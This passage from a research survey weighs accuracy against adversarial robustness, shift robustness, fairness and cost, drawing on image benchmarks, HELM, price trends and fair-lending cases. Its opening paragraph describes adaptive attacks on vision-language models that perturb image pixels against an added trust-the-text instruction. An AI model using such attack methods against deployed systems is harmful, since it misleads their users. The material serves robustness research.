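McDonald and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks with full access to the model. They added an instruction to trust the text over the image, and repeated it to make the model spend more computation on it. With five copies of the instruction, the average number of steps an attack needed rose from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary LLaVA. Extra steps make an attack take more computation without necessarily preventing it, so the step count doesn't measure robust accuracy. The attacker could also change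 each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range. In one case, the successful attack on Delta2 made a soccer ball cube-shaped, so "cube" was arguably a correct answer.

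## Comparisons across published models

Researchers can also compare many existing models on the same tests, rather than changing a model and measuring the effect, as in the experiments so far. This design covers far more models, including some that few laboratories could afford to train. But published models differ in size, training data and method at once, so a pattern across them may not hold when a developer modifies a single model.

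### Why objectives can rise together across models

Suppose researchers publish three networks of different sizes, each in two versions, one trained with a low weight on resisting attacks and the other with a high weight.

| Network | Weight on robustness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 80% | 40% |
| | High | 76% | 45% |
| Medium | Low | 86% | 50% |
| | High | 82% | 55% |
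| Large | Low | 92% | 60% |
| | High | 88% | 65% |

In every network, the higher weight raises robust accuracy by 5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Across all six models, however, the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.77, because larger networks do better on both. Someone choosing among the six can therefore improve both accuracies by picking a larger network, but a developer who already has the large network still has to trade one for the other.

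A comparison can also exaggerate a trade-off. If the only published models were the robust small network and the less robust large one, their clean accuracies would differ by 16 points. Only 4 of those points would come from the training method, and the other 12 from network size.

### The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary image models

The RobustBench leaderboard lists the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained image models, but no ordinary models to compare them with. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard. The measure is

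accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − accuracy of an ordinary reference model.

Bunzel took some of the reference accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Others came from ordinary networks with the same architecture (the arrangement and size of a network's layers) as the robust model, or a similar one. The gaps in this table are averages, in percentage points:

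| Images and attack limit | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
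| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

The total change in the second row is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Bunzel describes the limit on this total as a weaker threat than the limit of 8/255 per pixel, which is consistent with the smaller gaps in that row.

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models depends heavily on which ordinary model is the reference. On CIFAR-10 with the usual attack limit, the gap is 12.0 points against the best ordinary model but 7.6 against one with a matched architecture. More than a third of the larger gap therefore comes from comparing robust models with a better kind of network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap to the best ordinary model is almost twice the gap to the median one, because the ordinary models on the list range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy.

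Matching by architecture is only approximate for many of the models. Bunzel matched 184 of the 186, but 94 of the matches are stand-ins, because nobody had published the exact network's accuracy after ordinary training. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network (the numbers give depth and width). If the larger network would be more accurate after ordinary training, the stand-in makes the gap look too small. This may be why one robust WideResNet-70-16 appears to be 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

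The stand-ins probably have the opposite effect on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a matched gap of −20.2 points, which implies a reference of 95.3%. That is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The reference for a similar network, WideResNet-28-10, is 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and against that figure the gap would be only 5.6 points. Using exact matches only gives these averages:

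| Images and attack limit | Exact matches | Gap, exact matches only | Gap, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | −7.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | −14.0 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Even an exact match is not a controlled experiment, because the two networks may have been trained differently. About a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 group used extra training data, which tends to raise accuracy and so hides part of the loss from adversarial training. Bunzel's reference accuracies for ImageNet come from an older, weaker training recipe, which also makes the gap look smaller. Still, the CIFAR-10 figure is close to the 7.9 points that Raghunathan and colleagues measured when they trained their own models with and without adversarial training.

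The leaderboard also shows the pattern from the invented example. In the main CIFAR-10 group, the ten most robust models have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. The ten most robust models in each of the other three groups also have above-average clean accuracy. Nearly all the robust models are still less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, so comparing robust models only with each other could misleadingly suggest that robustness and accuracy go together.

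The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model up to that year. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, and the gap was just under 14 points. RobustBench had no models newer than 2024 when Bunzel used it, so these figures don't cover more recent methods.

### How weak attacks hide a trade-off

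VanillaBench can compare robust accuracies from many papers because RobustBench tests every model with the same suite of attacks, AutoAttack. Before such suites were common, each paper chose its own attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* shows how misleading this can be. In that paper, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, the method in which a weight β balances robustness against clean accuracy. These two training runs had identical settings and differed only in their random seeds:

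| Run | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

Judged by clean accuracy and PGD, the unstable run dominates the regular one. AutoAttack shows that it is only about half as robust.

The cause is gradient masking. PGD chooses each step from the gradient of the loss at the current image. In the unstable run, the loss surface was so jagged that PGD often missed nearby changes that would cause a misclassification. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and doesn't use the gradient. Square Attack alone cut the unstable model's accuracy to 12.2%. An attack that uses less information about the model should not do better than one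 that uses more, so a result like this is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Gradient masking was common with some settings and absent with others. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With the settings above, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. Either doubling the batch size or raising β from 3 to 6 eliminated the unstable runs. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was unstable with a β of 1, and none was with a β of 3 or 6.

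A low β is the setting a developer would choose for high clean accuracy, so gradient masking distorts one end of the trade-off curve more than the other. Li and colleagues also trained CIFAR-100 models with the common practice of lowering the learning rate during training. The results are averages over three runs:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
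| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Lowering β from 6 to 1 adds 7 points of clean accuracy and reduces robust accuracy by almost 20 points, as measured with AutoAttack. The trade-off nearly disappears when robust accuracy is measured with PGD, which shows a drop of less than a point only because it is a weaker attack.

Changes to training can also correct the problem. Li and colleagues monitored a measure of gradient masking and added random noise to a few batches of images whenever it rose too high. The seeds that had produced unstable runs then averaged 20.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the regular runs. A standard suite such as AutoAttack makes comparisons fairer, although its figures are still upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

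### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Robustness to distribution shift often behaves quite differently from robustness to attack. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They trained many of the models themselves, but varied the design, size, settings and amount of data freely and looked for a pattern across all of them. For each model, they plotted accuracy on new data from the training population against accuracy on a shifted population. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line:

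| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in a similar way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras, networks without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

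R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

The lines are straight only on the probit scale. Miller and colleagues used the function Φ⁻¹ to convert each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

They also give a simple model in which such a line appears. Two equally common classes have average features μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Now suppose that the population changes in three ways. The averages shrink or grow by a factor a, the spread changes by a factor c, and the averages also move a distance k in a random direction Δ. Then

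Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + k × (θ·Δ) / (cσ‖θ‖).

With thousands of features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. The remaining slope, a/c, is the same for every classifier, so they all lie near one line.

This model may also explain why accuracy is a poor guide to robustness against attacks. An attacker chooses Δ after seeing the classifier, which can make the last term large, so two classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar data can have very different accuracies under attack.

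The shift gap can shrink as models move up the line. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% familiar accuracy would have 75.8% on the shifted data, a drop of 8.3 points, while a model with 97.7% would have 91.9%, a drop of 5.8. Despite the different gaps, both models are exactly as robust as their familiar accuracy predicts. Researchers call a model's distance above the line its *effective robustness*, which separates unusual robustness from ordinary improvements in accuracy.

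### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions. In tumor detection from tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, as their simple model would predict.

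Pretraining on other data can also move models to a different line. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 36 image classifiers with 39 vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and found that the two families formed separate lines on all four shifted datasets. A vision-language model could therefore be less accurate than an ordinary classifier on familiar data but more accurate on shifted data, even though accuracy on the two rose together within each family.

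The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can even become negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can happen when data is noisy and includes nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, linear classifiers must have large error on shifted data, and they demonstrate the effect on synthetic and real data.

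Across models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also have a strong positive correlation for a whole dataset but a negative one for most of its cases. Suppose one model is 80% accurate on familiar data and another is 90% accurate. On three quarters of the shifted cases, the first model is right 72% of the time and the second 70%. On the remaining quarter, the first is right 60% of the time and the second 90%. The second model's overall accuracy on the shifted data is therefore higher, at 75% compared with 69%, even though it is less accurate on most of the cases.

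Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. Across 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86, but in a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. Patients with a condition affecting the lining of the lungs were more common in this subset. The correlation was also negative in about half of a dataset of online comments, but in a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest such subset contained only 6% of the shifted images.

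An algorithm that searches for negative correlations is likely to find some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used one set of models to choose the subset of cases and another to test it. They also found that random subsets kept the positive correlation, while the most frequently misclassified cases had a weak one. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the large subsets. But because the search picked the cases for their negative correlation, the size of a subset doesn't show how likely a hospital is to encounter a population like it.

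*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the leading benchmarks omit the shifts that would break the correlation between a model's accuracy on the original data and its accuracy on shifted data. A model that recognizes cows by the grass around them, for example, stays accurate if the new photographs also show cows on grass. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on such shortcuts, and recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the link between a shortcut and the right answer.

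The ranking of vision-language models can depend heavily on the test used. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 18 recent models whether particular objects were present in photographs. They ranked the models by their errors on questions about random objects, and then by how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.15).

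They propose predicting a model's error on a new set of questions with the formula

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance on the cue × share of questions on which the cue misleads.

Reliance is the extra error that a misleading cue causes, and it is measured by editing images. Suppose model P has an error rate of 10% without misleading cues and a reliance of 30 percentage points, while model Q has 14% and 5 points. If no questions are misleading, P is better. If 80% are, P's predicted error is 34% and Q's is 18%. Their predicted errors are equal when 16% of the questions are misleading, so which model is better depends on the use.

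On two image collections where 80% of the test questions were misleading, choosing a model by this formula gave an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by ordinary error. The formula did not help on a third collection, contrary to prediction. Accuracy on familiar data remains a reasonable first guide to performance under many mild shifts, but a developer who expects shortcuts to fail needs to test the model on data where they fail.

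### Many objectives on the same language models

The comparisons above cover one or two objectives. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 language models from 12 organizations on seven: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It used 16 core tasks, such as answering questions, summarizing articles and detecting toxic comments, and measured 98 of the 112 combinations of task and objective. Another 26 tasks tested specific abilities and risks.

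Before HELM, results were hard to compare because developers chose their own tests. On average, a model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and some prominent models had no task in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0% and gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. This took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. Standard prompts matter because changing the details of a prompt could move a model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a standard prompt may suit some models better than others.

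Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across the models. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, was best on all three. An Anthropic model was in the top three on each, although it had only 52 billion parameters and another leading model had 530 billion. Both the OpenAI and Anthropic models had received extra training to follow instructions, which few of the others had. The correlation may therefore reflect the benefits of better training. It doesn't show how making one model fairer would affect its accuracy or robustness.

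HELM's method of measuring fairness also contributes to the correlation. Liang and colleagues alter the prompts, for example by rewriting them in a different dialect, and calculate the model's accuracy on the version of each question where it does worst. The main fairness score is therefore a measure of accuracy, not a gap between groups. The robustness score is calculated the same way, with changes such as typing errors.

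When fairness is scored as the share of questions a model still answers correctly after the dialect changes, accurate models will usually have high fairness scores. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and loses 6 of those answers when the dialect changes scores 64%, while one that answers 50 correctly and loses 1 scores 49%. The first model counts as fairer, although it loses six times as many answers. Subtracting the accuracy after the change from the original accuracy would separate the effect of dialect from overall accuracy, but a very inaccurate model could then look fair because it has few correct answers to lose.

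HELM measured how well models predict text by different groups of people, in bits per byte, where lower is better. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, was the most accurate on a set of Twitter posts, but it scored 1.506 on posts in White English and 2.114 on posts in African American English. All the models generally had disparities of this kind where demographic information was available.

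The strong correlations also had exceptions. On a question-answering task about stories, the model TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% with altered prompts. The relationship between accuracy and calibration changed from task to task, which an average over all tasks would hide. More accurate models were worse calibrated on the HellaSwag reasoning test but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science test.

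Later comparisons tend to cover fewer of these objectives at once. VHELM extends HELM to vision-language models and, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), scores them by how often they beat GPT-4V. A win rate depends on the chosen opponent and doesn't measure the size of the difference. VanillaBench reports clean and robust accuracy but not fairness or running costs. Mohammad and Younis measure errors and reliance on misleading cues, but not gaps between groups of people. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark scores with prices, but its benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering rather than fairness or resistance to attack.

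An analyst who wants to compare current models on all four objectives would therefore have to combine results from different studies. This works only if the studies tested the same versions of the models. Mohammad and Younis, for example, ran half of their 30 candidate models with 4-bit quantization, which can change a model's answers, as the compression experiments showed. The error rates they measured for those models might not apply to the full-precision versions that another study tested for speed or fairness.

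### Why a cost frontier needs a date

Prices are especially hard to combine because they change quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. This compounds to about a 13-fold drop each year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question. On a graph of score against cost, o3 went from a strong position to being dominated by a much cheaper model, although o3 itself had not changed.

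Comparing prices from different dates can make a trade-off appear where none exists. Suppose an analyst has a January price for a robust model and a July price for an ordinary model with the same benchmark score. At the average rate of decline, a factor of 13 a year, prices for that score would fall by a factor of 3.6 in six months. The robust model would look 3.6 times as expensive even if robustness added nothing to its cost. A compression method that halves a model's cost saves about as much as three months of falling prices, so a comparison of compressed and uncompressed models also needs prices from the same date.

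No single correction works for every score. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese news article about the Epoch AI report, reports that prices fall fastest for scores near the limit of what models can do. When models first reach a score, its cost falls by 66% per quarter, or about 75-fold per year, and the decline slows after about two years. Adjusting an old price by the 13-fold average could therefore give a result that is wrong by a large factor.

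Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score and the benchmark. That analysis used the price per million tokens, while the newer report measures the cost of answering a question. These measures can differ because a model with a low price per token may generate many more tokens before it answers.

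According to the news article, the Epoch AI estimates are also limited because developers may have trained some models to do well on the benchmarks, and because three years of data are not enough to establish every trend. A cheaper model with the same exam score may also be less fair or easier to attack. An analyst would have to test both GPT-5.6 Luna and o3 for fairness and robustness to find out whether Luna also dominates o3 on those objectives.

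## Evidence from public services and lending

Most of the experiments so far used standard datasets, and their results did not affect decisions about real people. Public agencies and lenders work under constraints that such datasets usually leave out. A program may have a fixed number of places, the law may limit the use of race or sex, and lenders do not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. These constraints affect both the size of a trade-off and whether it can be measured.

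### Choosing whom to help with a fixed number of places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied four problems in which an organization can help only some of those who need it. Three came from the researchers' work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers raise money for their classrooms. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compared several fairness methods on the same four problems.

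| Problem | Outcome to predict | Base rate | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Not returning the next year | 25% | 10,000 students | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
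| Classroom fundraising | Not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who turn out to have the outcome. When the number of places is fixed, each extra correct selection means one fewer missed case, so precision also determines ordinary accuracy and the overall true positive rate.

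Their fairness measure is the ratio of the groups' true positive rates. They chose it because failing to reach someone in need matters more in these programs than offering help unnecessarily. When places are scarce, the ratio can be large even though the equal opportunity gap is small. If a program reaches 6% of the people in need in one group and 3% in the other, the ratio is 2 and the gap is 3 percentage points.

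The researchers gave each group its own threshold to equalize the rates. They trained models on past data, then used a later period to choose a model and divide the places between the groups. They applied that division to a still later period to measure precision and fairness.

Without this adjustment, the better-served group's true positive rate was 50% higher in the mental health problem, and the disparity reached 250% in the dropout problem. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by at most 1 point in any of the four problems. The differences in precision were not statistically significant, but a test with only a few time periods could easily miss a modest loss, so their small size is better evidence that the adjustment had little effect on precision.

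The result held on average across models, not just for one unusually good one. When Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted every model they had trained for one period of the mental health problem, precision fell by an average of only 0.06 points. The adjustment also brought the true positive rates of Black and white people close together. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied more.

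Lamba and colleagues found that only methods that set a separate threshold for each group consistently removed the disparities without an appreciable loss of precision, which agrees with Cruz and Hardt's results on census data. Removing race from the mental health models made them slightly less fair on average.

### Why the loss was so small

Suppose 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B need help, and a program has 500 places. With the same threshold for everyone, 400 places go to group A and 100 to group B, and 55% of the people selected in each group need help. The program therefore reaches 220 of the people in need in group A (11%) and 55 of those in group B (5.5%).

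The agency can equalize these rates by moving places from group A to group B. The first moves barely reduce the number of correct selections, because they affect only people close to the shared threshold. If the people who lose their places have an average probability of 50% and those who gain them have 45%, moving 79 places raises group B's rate to about 9% and lowers group A's to the same level. The program then makes about 271 correct selections instead of 275, so precision falls from 55% to 54.2%.

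If the people who gain places have only a 30% probability, the agency has to move 100 places, and precision falls to 51%. This could happen if the model had much less useful information about group B. Rodolfa and colleagues cite such differences in predictive performance as one reason to expect larger trade-offs elsewhere.

Their other reason is that the programs have few places. A short list contains mostly people at high risk, so moving one place changes the true positive rates considerably. In the mental health problem, precision was nearly five times the base rate of 12%, so more than half of those selected were later booked into jail. A program with many more places would reach people at much lower risk. If only 10% of the people near the threshold needed help, each move would change the rates much less, and the agency would have to move many more places. Rodolfa and colleagues found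 no loss of precision at any list size they tried in the mental health problem, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, offer a different explanation, that searching broadly through ways of building a system reveals better combinations of fairness and performance. This may help, but it can't be the main reason here, because adjusting the thresholds of an average model lowered precision so little.

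Some people can lose help even when making a program fairer reduces its precision only slightly. In the first version of the example, the program reaches about 35 more people in need in group B but 39 fewer in group A, so the people running it still have to choose who goes without help.

### From past records to a running program

Testing a model on data from a later period is more realistic than using the random splits in most benchmarks, because policies and populations change. It shows whether thresholds chosen this year still equalize the groups next year. Agencies can also compare a model with their current practice. On past data, the San Jose model had 30% higher precision than the city's existing system for prioritizing inspections, and a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its predictive accuracy.

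The fairness results, however, come entirely from past records. De Unánue and Sobrino emphasize that using a model can change the outcomes on which it is later judged. If outreach prevents a jail booking, the model selected someone who was never booked, so a successful intervention looks like a wrong prediction. If outreach works better for one group, the groups' measured true positive rates can diverge even though the model hasn't changed. A randomized trial could separate the effect of the outreach from the quality of the predictions.

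The evidence also comes from one research team and four problems. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a model fitted to one organization generally won't work in another without being rebuilt, so even a successful trial in Kansas would be weak evidence about a different county. Neither Rodolfa and colleagues nor Lamba and colleagues compared fairness with running costs or resistance to tampering. Their later test periods provide some evidence about distribution shift, although many things may have changed at once.

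### Searching for a fairer lending model

A US lender probably can't use separate thresholds for each group. It can instead look for a less discriminatory alternative, which in this case means a single model for all applicants that predicts about as well as the current one but has a smaller disparity between groups. Some lenders hire specialists for this work. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), SolasAI, one of the plaintiffs, develops software to detect and reduce discrimination in credit models.

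A typical search has four steps:

1. Measure the current model's disparity, for example in approval rates. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so analysts often estimate it from names and addresses.
2. Train alternatives with different features or hyperparameters, or with a penalty for disparity.
3. Discard the alternatives that predict worse than the current model by more than a set tolerance.
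4. Choose the remaining model with the smallest disparity, then test it on newer data.

Such a search can succeed because equally accurate models often make different decisions about the same people, as the earlier experiments showed. Lamba and colleagues tried a simple version on their public-service problems. They took the models whose precision was within a set margin of the best, then chose the one with the smallest disparity. But reducing disparities this way generally required a considerable loss of precision. They chose among models trained only for accuracy, so a lender that also changed the features or added a fairness penalty might do better.

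The two sides in a dispute may also disagree about whether an alternative model is as good as the current one. Suppose the current model has a default rate of 4.0% among approved borrowers and a demographic parity gap of 12 points. An auditor tries 200 alternatives on last year's applications and finds one with the same default rate and a gap of 9 points. On this year's applications, the alternative has a default rate of 4.3% and a gap of 10 points, while the current model's results are unchanged.

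The lender can argue that the best of 200 models was bound to look good on the data used to choose it. The auditor can reply that the lender probably chose its own model in a similar way, and that the increase in defaults may be due to chance. With 10,000 approved loans, a default rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The fairest way to compare the models is to test both on applications that neither side used to build or choose them. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Auerbach and colleagues that splits the data to check whether an alternative exists.

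Even with new data, someone must decide how much worse an alternative can be and still be accepted. Liu and Molinari's test allows no increase in either group's error, which may be too strict. Accepting any loss that isn't statistically significant would be too lenient, because with few records even a costly loss may not be significant. It is better to agree on a tolerance in advance, based on what the extra defaults would cost.

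### US law in late 2026

US lenders now have a weaker legal reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and for decades regulators held that it covered disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group, even if unintended. As in employment law, a lender could be liable even for a justified practice if a less discriminatory one existed.

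On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective July 21, 2026, that reversed this position. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" from its regulation and stated that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule still covers neutral-looking criteria that a lender designs or applies as stand-ins for a protected characteristic with the intent to favor or disadvantage people.

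The CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing fair-lending law, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. Berry reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

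Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, in May. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB mainly argues that the act's wording does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that Congress modeled the act on employment law that covered such claims, and in the 1990s rejected bills to limit the act to intentional discrimination.

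The litigation was still under way at the end of October, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. The rule also doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015. But lenders may already be running fewer searches. SolasAI and another consultancy in the first lawsuit say they have lost work because of the rule, although as plaintiffs they have an interest in showing harm.

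### When the lender sees only some outcomes

Any comparison of lending models runs into the **selective-labels problem**: the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In this invented example, a lender tests a new model on 200 past applicants, 100 from each group:

| Group | Lender's past decision | Would repay | New model approves, of these | Would default | New model rejects, of these |
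|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved | 70 | 63 | 10 | 5 |
| A | Rejected | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| B | Approved | 30 | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| B | Rejected | 30 | 9 | 30 | 24 |

The lender knows the outcomes only for approved applicants. Among these 120 people, the new model is right about 100, an accuracy of 83.3%, and it approves 90% of the good borrowers in each group, so the equal opportunity gap appears to be zero.

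The model classifies 145 of all 200 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 72.5%. It approves 68 of the 80 good borrowers in group A (85%) but only 36 of the 60 in group B (60%), so the true gap is 25 percentage points. The test did not show this gap because the lender had rejected half of group B's good borrowers, and the new model does badly on those people.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct these errors. The lender can measure the demographic parity gap without outcome data, but it must include everyone who applied. The gap is 29 points among all applicants and only 5 among those the lender had approved.

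### Testing for a better rule with missing outcomes

Liu and colleagues introduced a method for this problem in June 2026 and revised it in October. One part of the method requires no assumption about why the lender approved some people and rejected others. This part measures accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the demographic parity gap.

The method compares the existing rule with an alternative by assuming that the existing rule is right about everyone whose outcome is missing, which is the assumption least favorable to the alternative. Suppose the two rules disagree about 20 of the 100 applicants in a group. Outcomes are known for 14 of the 20, and the alternative is right about 11 of them and the existing rule about 3. Even if the existing rule is right about the other 6, the alternative makes 2 fewer mistakes. If the same 14 outcomes were known but 10 were missing instead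 of 6, the existing rule might be right about 13 people and the alternative about 11, so it would be unclear from the data which rule is better.

If an alternative rule makes fewer errors in both groups under this assumption, and its parity gap is no larger, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues show how to find the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups. That rule doesn't use group membership as an input, so it is more useful to a lender than separate thresholds for each group.

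However, the lender must have seen both repayments and defaults among applicants with every combination of features. A lender that never approves anyone below a fixed credit score does not meet this condition, because it has no outcomes for those applicants. The theory also describes what the lender could conclude with unlimited data of this kind. Liu and colleagues are still developing the estimator and significance test needed to apply this part of the theory to a sample.

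The second part includes a significance test for a less discriminatory alternative and allows other measures of accuracy and fairness. It requires the stronger assumption that, among applicants with the same recorded features, approval is unrelated to group membership and to whether they would repay. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval and some chance of rejection.

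Under these conditions, the approved applicants can represent similar people who were rejected. If the lender approved 25 of 100 applicants with the same features, each approved applicant counts as four. If 20 of the 25 repaid, an estimated 80 of the 100 would have repaid.

The estimate would be too high if loan officers had interviewed all 100 and picked the most reliable without recording what they learned. Approving some applicants at random would avoid this problem, but the lender would have to accept some extra defaults. Without an application to real data, it isn't yet clear how often lenders' records meet either set of conditions.
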